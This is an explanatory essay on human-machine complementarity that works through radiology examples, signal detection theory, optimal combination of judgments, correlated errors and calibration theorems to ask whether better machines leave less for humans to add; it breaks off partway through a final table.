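# Does a More Reliable Machine Leave Less for Its Human Partner to Add?

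## What is human-machine complementarity, and how is it measured?

Human-machine complementarity occurs when a person and a machine, deciding together, do better than either would alone. Researchers study it in settings where a computer could make the decision by itself but a person has the final say, such as radiology, bail hearings or hiring. Some researchers call it synergy, and others call it complementary team performance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the latter term for a team "more accurate than either the AI or human acting independently". Researchers usually measure complementarity by accuracy, but *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that it can hold on any measure of performance. Machines now outperform people at many of these tasks and continue to improve, so it is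 an open question how much the person still adds and whether that contribution shrinks as machines get better.

Suppose a radiologist studies an MRI scan of a knee and writes down a diagnosis. A program then displays its own, and the radiologist makes a final decision, either keeping the first diagnosis or changing it. The radiologist and the program form a joint system, which is a human and a machine whose judgments together produce one decision. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which twelve radiologists worked this way with a simulated AI system. On their own, the radiologists were right 76% of the time and the machine 80%. After seeing the machine's verdicts, the radiologists were right 77% of the time.

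Those first two figures are the reliability, or accuracy, of each agent, meaning how often its judgment is correct on the task. The reliability gap is the difference between them, here four percentage points in the machine's favour. Augmentation means that the human does better with the machine than without it, as the radiologists did by one percentage point. Complementarity requires the joint system to be more accurate than both the human alone and the machine alone. This joint system was not complementary, because its 77% accuracy was lower than the machine's.

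A pair can therefore have augmentation without complementarity, and the gap between the two can be wide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people alone detected the fakes with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people with the AI's help with 69%. The help was worth 14 points to the people, yet anyone who wanted only accuracy would have done better to take the machine's answers as they stood. The same experimenters used the same design for classifying pictures of birds, again with a 73% machine. People alone reached 81% there and the joint system 90%, which is complementarity. (Across the experiments in the review, augmentation was the normal result and complementarity was not.)

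Definitions of complementarity vary a little. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) count a pair as complementary if its decisions are better than the machine's alone. When the machine is the stronger member, this means the pair outperforms both members working alone.

### One hundred knee scans

Overall accuracy doesn't show which cases each agent gets wrong. Campagner and colleagues published the full counts for 1,548 readings. The table below scales them to 100 cases, with slight rounding. The number in brackets is how many cases in that cell ended in a correct final diagnosis.

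| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right at first** | 62 (61) | 14 (13) | 76 (74) |
| **Human wrong at first** | 18 (3) | 6 (0) | 24 (3) |
| **Total** | 80 (64) | 20 (13) | 100 (77) |

Four measures follow from the table.

- The complementarity ratio is the joint system's accuracy divided by that of its better member: 77/80, or 0.96. Above 1 there is complementarity.
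- The difference from the better member is 77 − 80, or minus 3 points.
- The complementarity region is the share of cases on which the machine is wrong and the human is right: 14 in 100.
- The share of the machine's errors that the radiologists corrected is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

These radiologists corrected 13 of the machine's mistakes, about two thirds of them, but still did worse than the machine because they also overturned 16 of its 80 correct verdicts. Joint accuracy was therefore 80 + 13 − 16 = 77. In any joint system, accuracy equals the machine's accuracy, plus the errors the human corrects, minus the correct verdicts the human overturns.

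Most of the loss came from overrides, which are final decisions that follow the human's judgment over the machine's. The radiologists and the machine disagreed on 32 of the 100 cases, and the radiologists kept their first answer in 28 of them. They were right in 13 of those and wrong in 15. Rejecting correct advice is under-use of the machine, and accepting wrong advice is over-use, which led these radiologists to the wrong answer in only one case.

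The share of errors corrected therefore means little by itself. Schoeffer and colleagues work through ten yes-or-no decisions with a machine that is right on seven. A person who overrides every verdict corrects all three errors but gets only three of the ten decisions right. How often people accept advice is no more informative. Someone who accepts seven of the ten verdicts could get all ten decisions right or only four, depending on which three they reject.

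### The ratio and its ceiling

"Complementarity ratio" has no fixed published definition. Computational linguists use a similar term, "complementary rate", for a different quantity, the share of one system's errors that a second system gets right. In the knee table, that rate would be 14 out of 20, or 70%. It describes the two agents before anyone combines their answers.

This quantity has been used before under the name "ratio of means". Campero and colleagues (2022) proposed it as a standard test in *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* and computed it for 79 published results, finding a mean and median of about 1. The supplement to a later version, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, lists every result. The highest ratio, 1.36, came from a question-answering task on which people scored 57%, the machine 50% and the two together 78%. The lowest,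 0.44, came from a task of editing the ingredients in recipes, on which people scored 17%, the machine 75% and the two together 33%.

Some studies report the difference as well as the ratio. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model scored 0.5338 on a stock-ordering task, compared with 0.4842 for the better benchmark. The difference is 0.0496, and the ratio is about 1.10, a relative gain of 10.2%.

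A defect of the ratio is that it has little room to rise when the machine is strong. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the accuracy of the better member. That ceiling is 1.25 for an 80% machine, about 1.05 for a 95% machine, and about 1.01 for a 99% machine. A person who caught every error of the 99% machine would therefore barely change the ratio. Campero and colleagues propose dividing odds (the accuracy over the error rate) instead of accuracies. In one endoscopy result on their list, doctors found 93% of true cases alone and 96% with the machine. The plain ratio is 1.03, while the ratio of odds is 1.75, which better reflects that the misses fell by almost half.

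The paper by Vaccaro and colleagues in Nature Human Behaviour began as a version of the same work. Its *Peer Review Information* shows that one reviewer advised the team to give the ratio less emphasis, and the team replaced it with Hedges' g. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, so it can be used to compare studies that score performance in different units. Another reviewer objected that an average cannot capture the rare, ruinous errors that are the reason institutions keep people in the loop. The same reviewer predicted that the ratio "will rarely exceed 1" as technology progresses, but did not think this would end human-AI collaboration.

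### Potential and effect

A ratio near 1 could mean that the partners had little to gain from each other, or that they had a lot to gain and failed to get it. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) separate these possibilities in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. They define *complementarity potential* as the gap between the better member's performance and perfection, which consists of all that member's errors. The *complementarity effect* is the part of this gap that the joint system closes.

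They divide the potential into two parts. The inherent part consists of cases that only the weaker member gets right, so choosing the correct one of the two existing answers would be enough. The collaborative part consists of cases that both get wrong, so a right answer can only come from their exchange. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant cancer and an AI finds no cancer. By comparing their reasons, the two might arrive at the correct diagnosis, a benign one. The potential exists because one partner may have information that the other lacks (the doctor has met the patient), or because the two process the same information differently.

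In Hemmer and colleagues' worked example of 25 cases, the AI errs on 13, the human on 15, and both on 5. The potential is 13 cases, of which 8 are inherent (only the AI errs) and 5 are collaborative (both err). If the team makes 9 errors, the effect is 4, or 31% of the potential. The team gains three cases by adopting the human's correct answer and three by solving what neither could solve alone, but loses two that the AI would have got right.

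For the knee scans, the method gives a potential of 20, with 14 inherent and 6 collaborative, and an effect of minus 3. The radiologists secured 13 of the 14 inherent cases but lost more than that elsewhere. Hemmer and colleagues count such losses as a negative collaborative effect, which is a slightly odd label when a radiologist has simply kept a wrong first answer.

The collaborative part sometimes occurs even on yes-or-no questions. Campagner and colleagues also examined orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. Human and machine both started out wrong in 14 of 288 readings, and the final answer was right in 10 of those. The joint system reached 88% accuracy, against 79% for the doctors and 78% for the machine. Some of that gain may come from the second look rather than the machine's advice, because the two effects can't be separated using the counts.

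How much complementarity one finds also depends on the benchmark. The usual benchmark is the member that does better overall. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proposes a stricter one, the member that does better on each case. For the knee scans, this raises the benchmark from 80 to 94, since at least one of the two was right in 94 cases. A joint system that only chooses between the two answers can match this benchmark but cannot beat it. The benchmark is useful for showing what perfect selection would achieve, but it seems too strict as a test of whether the human is worth having, because a pair that scored 94 with an 80% machine would not count as complementary.

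### Sensitivity

Accuracy depends both on how well a judge can tell the possible states of the world apart and on how readily the judge gives one answer over the other. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every scan gives the radiologist an impression of a tear, which can be weak or strong. Torn knees tend to give stronger impressions than healthy ones, but the strength varies within each group, so the groups form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the judge is guessing.

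The judge also needs a cut-off above which to report a tear. An unbiased judge puts it midway between the peaks, at a distance of d′/2 from each. If torn and healthy knees are equally common, the judge is then right with probability

accuracy = Φ(d′/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy, a d′ of 2 gives 84%, and a d′ of 3 gives 93%. On these assumptions the radiologists' 76% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 and the machine's 80% to about 1.7.

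Bias lowers accuracy without changing d′. A judge with a d′ of 2 who reports a tear whenever the impression is stronger than that of the average healthy knee will catch 98% of the tears but raise a false alarm on half of the healthy knees. Accuracy drops from 84% to 74%, although the judge can still tell torn knees from healthy ones as well as before. d′ also has no upper limit, so it can register large improvements that look small as percentages. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy takes an extra 0.9 of d′, while going from 90% to 99% takes an extra 2.1. Theorists often model joint systems in these terms, as in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), because signal detection theory lets them calculate how much weight to give each partner's evidence.

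### Three claims about a better machine

"Better machines reduce complementarity" can mean three different things. Suppose a radiologist who is right 76% of the time works with a machine that is right 80% of the time. Together they are right 84% of the time, a ratio of 1.05. The hospital then replaces the machine with one that is right 90% of the time and changes nothing else. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes.

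| Joint accuracy with the 90% machine | Ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1.02 | The ratio has fallen, but the pair still beats the machine |
| 88% | 0.98 | The pair is now worse than the machine, but better than the old pair |
| 82% | 0.91 | The pair is worse than it was with the old machine |

The mildest claim is that the ratio falls as the machine improves. Because accuracy has a ceiling, something like this must happen eventually, and decisions can still improve every year as it does. A stronger claim is that the ratio drops below 1. If it does, the hospital has reason to ask whether the radiologist should still decide these cases, at least if the aim is accuracy. It has no reason to bring back the old machine, since patients get more correct diagnoses at 88% than they did at 84%.

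The strongest claim is that joint accuracy drops, and only this would be a reason to prefer the worse machine for the same arrangement. It is also by far the hardest to satisfy, because the human's net contribution must fall by more than the machine improves. The radiologist's net contribution, errors corrected minus correct verdicts changed to wrong ones, was plus 4 points with the old machine. For the pair's accuracy to be 82% with the new one, that contribution has to fall to minus 8, a drop of 12 points against the machine's gain of 10.

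## How much can a human add to a better machine if their judgments are combined perfectly?

The best possible combination of two judgments sets an upper limit on what a human can add to a machine. *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994) derives that limit from signal detection theory. Its ideal group uses its members' observations optimally, so the group's sensitivity depends on the number of members, how sensitive each one is, and how strongly their observations are correlated. The same equations apply whether a member is a person or a program. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) uses them as the standard for people working with an automated aid.

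### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the radiologist and the program each rate how strongly a scan suggests a tear, on scales where the random scatter of the ratings has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the radiologist then rates torn knees higher than healthy ones by the radiologist's d′, and the program does so by its own d′. If the hospital multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the two, these differences add up. The scatter adds up too, but more slowly, because a knee that happens to look worse than it is to the radiologist may look better than it is to the program. With weights a and b,

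joint d′ = (a × human d′ + b × machine d′) / √(a² + b²).

This is largest when each judge's weight is proportional to that judge's sensitivity, which gives

joint d′ = √(human d′² + machine d′²).

The formula has the same form as Pythagoras's theorem, with the two judges' sensitivities as the short sides and their joint sensitivity as the long one. If the two judges are equally sensitive, the pair's d′ is 41% higher than either's. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair's d′ is at most 12% higher than the better judge's, as Jones (2016) notes in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*.

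Combining judgments perfectly requires strong assumptions. The two judges must err independently, so that a radiologist's mistake on a torn knee doesn't make the program any more or less likely to misread it. Each judge must report how strong the evidence is, not just a verdict. Whoever combines the ratings must also know how sensitive each judge is.

The human's increment is the difference between the joint d′ and the machine's. Because the squares of the two sensitivities add up to the square of the joint one,

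increment = human d′² / (joint d′ + machine d′) ≈ human d′² / (2 × machine d′).

The approximation is accurate when the machine is much more sensitive than the human. Doubling the machine's sensitivity then roughly halves what the same human adds. The human's contribution grows with the square of their sensitivity, so a human who is twice as sensitive adds about four times as much.

The table pairs a human whose d′ is 1, and who alone is right 69% of the time, with four successively better machines. The number in brackets is the upper limit of the ratio.

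| Machine d′ | Machine alone | Joint d′ | Joint accuracy | Gain in points | Ratio (ceiling) | Machine's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 1.41 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 1.099 (1.446) | 22% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.24 | 86.8% | 2.7 | 1.032 (1.189) | 17% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 3.16 | 94.3% | 1.0 | 1.011 (1.072) | 15% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 4.12 | 98.0% | 0.3 | 1.003 (1.023) | 14% |

From the first row to the last, the gain in accuracy shrinks by a factor of 22, but the gain in d′ shrinks only from 0.41 to 0.12, a factor of about 3.4. Most of the drop in the accuracy gain therefore occurs because the same increase in d′ adds fewer percentage points when accuracy is already near 100%.

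The share of errors removed changes little after the first two rows. As the machine's d′ grows without limit, the share falls toward a floor of 1 − e^(−h²/8), where h is the human's d′. That floor is about 12% for a human with a d′ of 1 and 39% for a human with a d′ of 2. But a stronger machine leaves fewer errors to remove. In 1,000 cases, the weakest machine makes 309 errors and the human helps remove 69 of them, while the strongest makes 23 and the human helps remove three. A hospital would have to decide whether three more correct diagnoses are worth a radiologist's time on 1,000 scans.

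The ceiling on accuracy hides this stability when the benefit is measured as a ratio. If the same human works with a machine that is right 95% of the time, perfect combination raises accuracy to 95.7%. That is only 1.008 times the machine's accuracy, out of a possible 1.053, yet it removes 14% of the machine's errors. We should therefore expect the ratio to move towards 1 as machines improve, even if the human still contributes about as large a share of the possible improvement as before.

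For the knee scans, the formula combines the radiologists' d′ of about 1.4 with the machine's 1.7 to give 2.2, or 86% accuracy if torn and healthy knees are equally common. The radiologists achieved only 77% when they used the machine.

### When both sides give only a verdict

A human can add much less when the judges give only verdicts, with no measure of confidence. Suppose the radiologist is right 76% of the time and the machine 80%, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that torn and healthy knees are equally common, that each judge recognises both equally well, and that a missed tear is as bad as a false alarm.

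Out of 100 scans, the two will then disagree on about 34. The machine will be right on 19 of these and the radiologist on 15. Nobody can tell from the verdicts alone which disagreements the radiologist got right, so the best policy is always to side with the machine. Accuracy is then exactly 80%, and the radiologist has added nothing. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves this for any two independent judges who are both better than chance.

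The result is a special case of a voting rule that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains, the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. The radiologist's vote weighs 1.15 and the machine's 1.39. With only two voters, the heavier vote always wins, however small the difference, so a person adds nothing to this machine's accuracy whether they are right 51% or 79% of the time.

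Even so, the radiologist's verdict carries information. When the two agree, they are right 93% of the time, and when they disagree, the machine is right only 56% of the time. This would be a good reason to ask for a third opinion on the disagreements. If a second radiologist with the same accuracy also votes, the two humans together outweigh the machine, and the majority of the three is right 87% of the time. Once the machine's accuracy passes about 91%, however, its vote outweighs both of theirs. (Two radiologists with similar training probably share some errors, so 87% is optimistic.)

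The limit also depends on the two states being about equally common. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83% chance. If missing a case and treating a healthy person are equally bad, it is best to treat only the people both have flagged. In a million people, this produces about 610 errors, compared with 1,000 if nobody is treated.

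Campagner and colleagues call this rule "diagnostic skepticism". Its opposite, "diagnostic alertness", accepts a positive verdict from either side and suits common conditions. Such rules work only in the right circumstances. Campagner and colleagues also cite a "no free lunch" theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule using only the two overall accuracies generally can't beat both agents. To beat both reliably, a pair needs some information about the individual case.

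### What confidence adds

Graded confidence is information of that kind. The machine will be nearly certain on some of the 34 disagreements and close to a coin toss on others, so the pair can now treat them differently.

The gain depends a good deal on whose confidence is available. An online supplement, *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, gives the best rule for a person who has graded evidence but gets only a yes or a no from the machine. The person should accept weaker evidence of a tear after a yes and demand stronger evidence after a no, and the shift should be larger when the machine is more reliable. The table below applies this rule to the human with a d′ of 1, then reverses the roles. Each entry is the gain over the machine alone, in percentage points.

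| Machine d′ | Verdicts only | Only the human's evidence is graded | Only the machine's evidence is graded | Both are graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If a strong machine gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the human can add almost nothing. The best machine in the table is right 43 times for every time it is wrong, so overturning its verdict takes evidence stronger than 43 to 1 against it. A human with a d′ of 1 has evidence that strong in only about one in 1,800 of the cases the machine gets wrong. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer, 2020) similarly concludes that combining a user with a yes-or-no aid often adds little to what the better of the two could do alone.

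When the machine reports its confidence, by contrast, even a plain verdict from the human keeps about two thirds of its possible value, because it can settle the cases where the machine gives the options nearly equal probability. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, develops algorithms for cases where the machine supplies probabilities and the person supplies only a label.

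*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives a simple policy for using the machine's confidence. The person follows the machine unless its confidence drops below a switch-point, the level at which the machine and the person are equally likely to be right. How much the person can add depends on the machine's *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Like d′, it is the distance between the averages of two bell curves, in units of their spread.

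Suppose a radiologist is right 76% of the time on every kind of scan, and the machine is right 80% of the time with a metacognitive sensitivity of 1. By Li and Steyvers' formula, the radiologist should decide 31% of the scans. The machine would get only 60% of those right, so handing them over raises the pair's accuracy to 85%. The assumption that the radiologist does as well on these scans as on any others is weak, because scans that the machine often gets wrong may well be hard for people too.

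Under this policy, a more accurate machine can make the pair less accurate, even if the human uses it without error. The same radiologist would reach 93.8% with a machine that is right 90% of the time and has a metacognitive sensitivity of 2, but only 92.5% with one that is right 92% of the time and has a metacognitive sensitivity of 1. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. In an experiment where 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation, they confirmed that it can happen. It does not happen in the first table, where a higher d′ improves both the machine's verdicts and its graded evidence.

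### Correlated errors and the accuracy gap

Real judges rarely err independently. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a model that allows for correlated errors and more than two possible answers. They had 145 people sort photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Each of the 1,200 photographs appeared at four levels of distortion. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures and gave a probability for every category.

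In the model, each judge has a hidden score for every category. The true category's score is higher on average, and the size of that advantage is the judge's sensitivity. The scores also contain random noise, and ρ is the correlation between the human's noise and the machine's. The model gets the machine's scores directly from its probabilities, but infers the human's from the chosen category and the confidence rating. After learning these relationships from pictures whose true categories are known, the model uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable category for each new picture.

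Translated into d′, their result for a human and a machine is

joint d′ = √[(human d′² + machine d′² − 2ρ × human d′ × machine d′) / (1 − ρ²)].

With no correlation, this is the formula for Sorkin and Dai's ideal group. A human with a d′ of 1 and a machine with a d′ of 2 then reach 2.24 together. At a correlation of 0.4 they reach only 2.01, and at 0.5 they reach exactly 2, which is the machine's own sensitivity. The human adds nothing when the correlation equals the weaker judge's sensitivity divided by the stronger one's. With a better machine, this happens at a lower correlation. If the machine's d′ is 4, the same human adds nothing at a correlation of 0.25.

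When the correlation rises above that point, the pair can gain again. The best rule now gives the human's evidence a negative weight, using it to estimate the noise the two share and subtracting that estimate from the machine's score. Steyvers and colleagues note that a higher correlation can help when the two judges differ greatly in performance. A hospital seems unlikely to employ a radiologist for this purpose.

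Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between people and networks, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A human and a machine were therefore more useful to each other than two of a kind would be at the same level of skill. To count as complementary, the mixed pair had to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, which is a stricter test than beating its own better member. It passed only when the difference in accuracy between the human and the machine fell within a fairly narrow band. With the correlations they used to draw that band, a human needs about 72% of the machine's sensitivity to be a better partner for it than a second machine. If human and machine errors were uncorrelated, 41% would be enough.

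Their experiment also supports the point about confidence. On the most distorted pictures, combining the two labels alone gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding the people's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%, adding the networks' probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who gave one rating per picture while the networks gave 16 probabilities. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) likewise treats differing errors and confidence that tracks accuracy as the two requirements for complementarity.

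### Why the ratio need not fall below 1

A perfect combination can never be less accurate than the machine, however weak the human is and however strongly their errors are correlated, because it can always ignore the human. Amin and colleagues make the same argument for any piece of information and conclude that failures of complementarity must come from the way people use the machine's advice. A pair can match its better member even without combining judgments perfectly. Under the rule that Bartlett and McCarley call "best decides", the less sensitive judge defers every time. If a joint system is less accurate than its machine, as the knee radiologists were, this crude rule would be more accurate.

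This holds only if accuracy is the goal. A hospital that considers a missed tear much worse than a false alarm may rightly accept some loss of accuracy to catch more tears. People can also combine judgments badly without being careless, because the ideal weights require knowledge they often lack. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study decision makers who are unsure how good the available information is. They find that such decision makers can still guarantee an improvement when the machine's errors are negatively correlated with the human's.

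Giving both judges' evidence equal weight is ideal when they are equally sensitive, but as the machine improves, it can make the pair less accurate than the machine alone. If the human's d′ is 1 and the machine's is 2, the pair is right 85.6% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the machine alone. If the machine's d′ rises to 3, the pair's accuracy rises to 92.1%, but the machine alone is right 93.3% of the time. With equal weighting, the pair does worse than the machine alone once the human has less than about 41% of the machine's sensitivity.

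## Does it matter which cases the human and the machine get wrong?

Two equally accurate machines can differ greatly in how much a human can add. Suppose a radiologist misreads 24 of 100 knee scans, and two machines each misread 20 of them. The first machine errs only on scans that the radiologist also misreads. Its complementarity region is empty, so the pair can't get more than 80 scans right by choosing between their two answers. The second machine errs only on scans that the radiologist reads correctly. Its complementarity region contains 20 scans, and the pair would get all 100 right if they always chose the correct answer.

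The second machine is a better partner only if someone can tell which scans it gets wrong. It disagrees with the radiologist on 44 scans and is right on 24 of them, so without further information it is still best to side with the machine every time. A human and a machine have misaligned capabilities if the human is not strong on the cases where the machine fails, or if nobody can tell which cases those are.

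### Strengths that vary with the type of case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) sort cases into types and give the human and the machine an average error on each type. The pair's error on a type is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the human can differ from type to type. In their example, doctors use an algorithm to help grade a disease from 0 to 5. Patients fall into two equally common types, and the table gives the average error in grades.

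| | Doctor alone | Machine alone | Weight on the doctor | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| **Type 2** | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The pair beats the machine, although the machine is much better than the doctor on average. On each type of case, the pair's error differs from the machine's by the doctor's weight times the difference between the doctor's error and the machine's. The doctor's input adds 0.24 to the error on type 1 and removes 0.34 on type 2, so the average error falls by 0.05.

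Both the strengths and the weights matter. In a second example, the averages and weights are the same but the strengths differ less. The doctor's errors are 1 on type 1 cases and 0.5 on type 2, and the machine's are 0.35 and 0.65. The pair's error is then 0.53, slightly worse than the machine's. If the doctor also trusts their own judgment in the wrong places, giving it 90% of the weight on type 1 and 10% on type 2, the pair's error is 0.79, worse than either member's.

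We can use the same arithmetic to compare upgrades. Suppose the hospital in the first example gets a new machine with an average error of 0.40 instead of 0.50, and the doctors keep their weights.

| Where the machine improves | Machine's error, type 1 | Machine's error, type 2 | Machine alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Only on type 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
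| Equally on both | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Only on type 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.425 |

All three upgrades make the pair more accurate, but complementarity remains only if the machine improves on the cases where it was already strong. If it narrows the gap on the doctors' best cases, the pair becomes less accurate than the machine alone, even though the doctors are still better on type 2.

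Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible under their rules if one member has the lower error on every type of case, or if the human's weight is the same on every type. The first result could apply to many tasks if machines keep improving, since a machine may eventually have the lower error on every type anyone has thought to distinguish.

That result assumes that the pair's error on each type lies between the errors of its members. The assumption suits a person who picks one of two answers, but it rules out any gain from pooling independent evidence. Such pooling could let the ideal pair in the previous section beat a machine that was better than the human on every kind of scan. The result also depends on how finely one divides the cases. A machine might beat radiologists in every age group and still lose to them on knees with metal implants. If every scan counts as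 its own type, a machine that gives yes-or-no verdicts leads on every type only when the complementarity region is empty.

The pair's error can be just as low when the human and the machine find the same type difficult. In another of the examples, the doctor's errors are 1.48 and 0.02 and the machine's are 0.53 and 0.47, so both do worse on type 1. With the original weights, the pair's error is again 0.45. This is encouraging, because blurry images are probably harder for both doctors and machines.

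Under these rules, a complementary pair can't improve on the unaided human for every type of case. To do that, the machine would have to be better than the human on every type, and then the pair couldn't be complementary. In the first example, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when their doctors start using the machine. If the types correspond to race or sex, the hospital lowers its average error while raising the error for one group.

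### Why well-calibrated confidence is not enough

Donahue and colleagues' doctors must adjust how much they rely on the machine to suit the type of patient. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that giving each case to whichever judge is more confident isn't guaranteed to work, even if both report their confidence accurately.

Their theorem has the following assumptions:

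- The question has two possible answers, and the goal is to get as many cases right as possible.
- Each judge gives a probability and is calibrated. Of all the scans to which a judge gives a 70% chance of a tear, 70% do show a tear.
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a verdict, with no element of chance.
- The rule uses nothing except the probabilities. Its designer can't assume that the judges err independently and has no record of how their probabilities and the truth go together.

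Peng and colleagues show that, under these conditions, a rule guaranteed never to be less accurate than the *worse* judge must essentially always follow the same judge. It may deviate only to follow another judge who is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident judge are all less accurate than the worse judge in some situations.

Here is a small example for averaging, built with the method of their proof. Four of 18 knees are torn.

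| Knees | Truth | Radiologist's probability of a tear | Machine's probability of a tear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Torn | 67% | 25% | 46% |
| 2 | Torn | 25% | 67% | 46% |
| 1 | Healthy | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | Healthy | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | Healthy | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| 6 | Healthy | 0% | 25% | 13% |

Both judges are calibrated. For example, the radiologist gives three knees a 67% chance of being torn, and two of them are. Each judge alone is right on 15 knees, missing two tears and raising one false alarm. The average of their probabilities is never above 50%, so it misses all four tears and is right on 14 knees.

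The pair does better under the permitted exception, getting 16 of the 18 cases right when the radiologist decides and the machine overrules only when it is certain. Someone with records of past cases could get all 18 right, because they would notice that a 67% from one judge and a 25% from the other always means a tear. Calibration is a guide to how far to trust one judge's probability on its own, but not to how far to trust it once the other judge has given a different one.

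The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, and it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. The formulas in the previous section avoid it by assuming that the errors are independent or that their correlation is known. The theorem also doesn't cover every goal. For example, if the penalty is the square of the error in the probability, averaging never does worse than the worse judge. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two possible answers.

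Still, the assumptions fit fairly well when an ordinary doctor looks at an ordinary risk score. Such a doctor rarely has a record of how the machine's mistakes relate to their own. Peng and colleagues point to methods that learn from such records. One of them, by Alur and others (2024), finds groups of cases that one judge cannot tell apart and checks whether the other judge can.

### Counting the same evidence twice

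A doctor may also misjudge how much of the machine's advice is new. Suppose a blood test worries the doctor, and the machine, which has the same test result, recommends treatment. The doctor may take this as a second opinion, though it rests partly on the same evidence. Treating shared evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*, and Amin and colleagues model how it affects a human-machine pair as the machine improves.

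The human and the machine estimate an unknown number, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital. The loss is the average squared error. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error, replaces accuracy as the measure of quality. Before seeing any evidence, everyone has a prior estimate with precision τ₀.

The evidence consists of many small, equally informative cues with independent errors. The human averages one set of cues and the machine another. The precision of each average, τH for the human and τA for the machine, is proportional to the number of cues in it. The *overlap coefficient* λ is the share of the machine's cues that the human already has. If the machine uses 100 cues and the human has 45 of them, λ is 0.45.

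The human then combines the prior, their own estimate and the machine's, weighting each by its precision. This would be ideal if the two sets of cues were separate. Because they overlap, the shared cues count twice. With T = τ₀ + τH + τA, the pair's loss is

joint loss = 1/T + 2λτA/T².

The first term is the loss if no cues were shared. The second is the extra loss from overlap, partly because the machine has less to add and partly because the human counts some evidence twice. The loss is 1/(τ₀ + τH) for the human alone and 1/(τ₀ + τA) for the machine alone.

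Comparing these losses gives two thresholds. The pair does better than the human alone when

τA > (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1).

If less than half of the machine's information is familiar to the human, the right-hand side is negative and even a poor machine helps. This is the threshold for augmentation. The machine alone does better than the pair when

τA > [τH − 2λτ₀ + √((τH − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτH(τ₀ + τH))] / 4λ,

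which Amin and colleagues call the automation threshold.

Suppose the prior and the human both have a precision of 1, so the human alone has a loss of 0.500. At an overlap of 0.45, the machine alone becomes the best choice once it is about 1.55 times as precise as the human. At an overlap of 0.67, it only needs to be about 1.10 times as precise. Above an overlap of 0.75, the pair is never the best choice, and the hospital should switch from the human to the machine as soon as the machine is more precise. The table gives the losses for four machines (lower is better).

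| Machine's precision | Machine alone | Pair, λ = 0.45 | Pair, λ = 0.45, no double counting | Pair, λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
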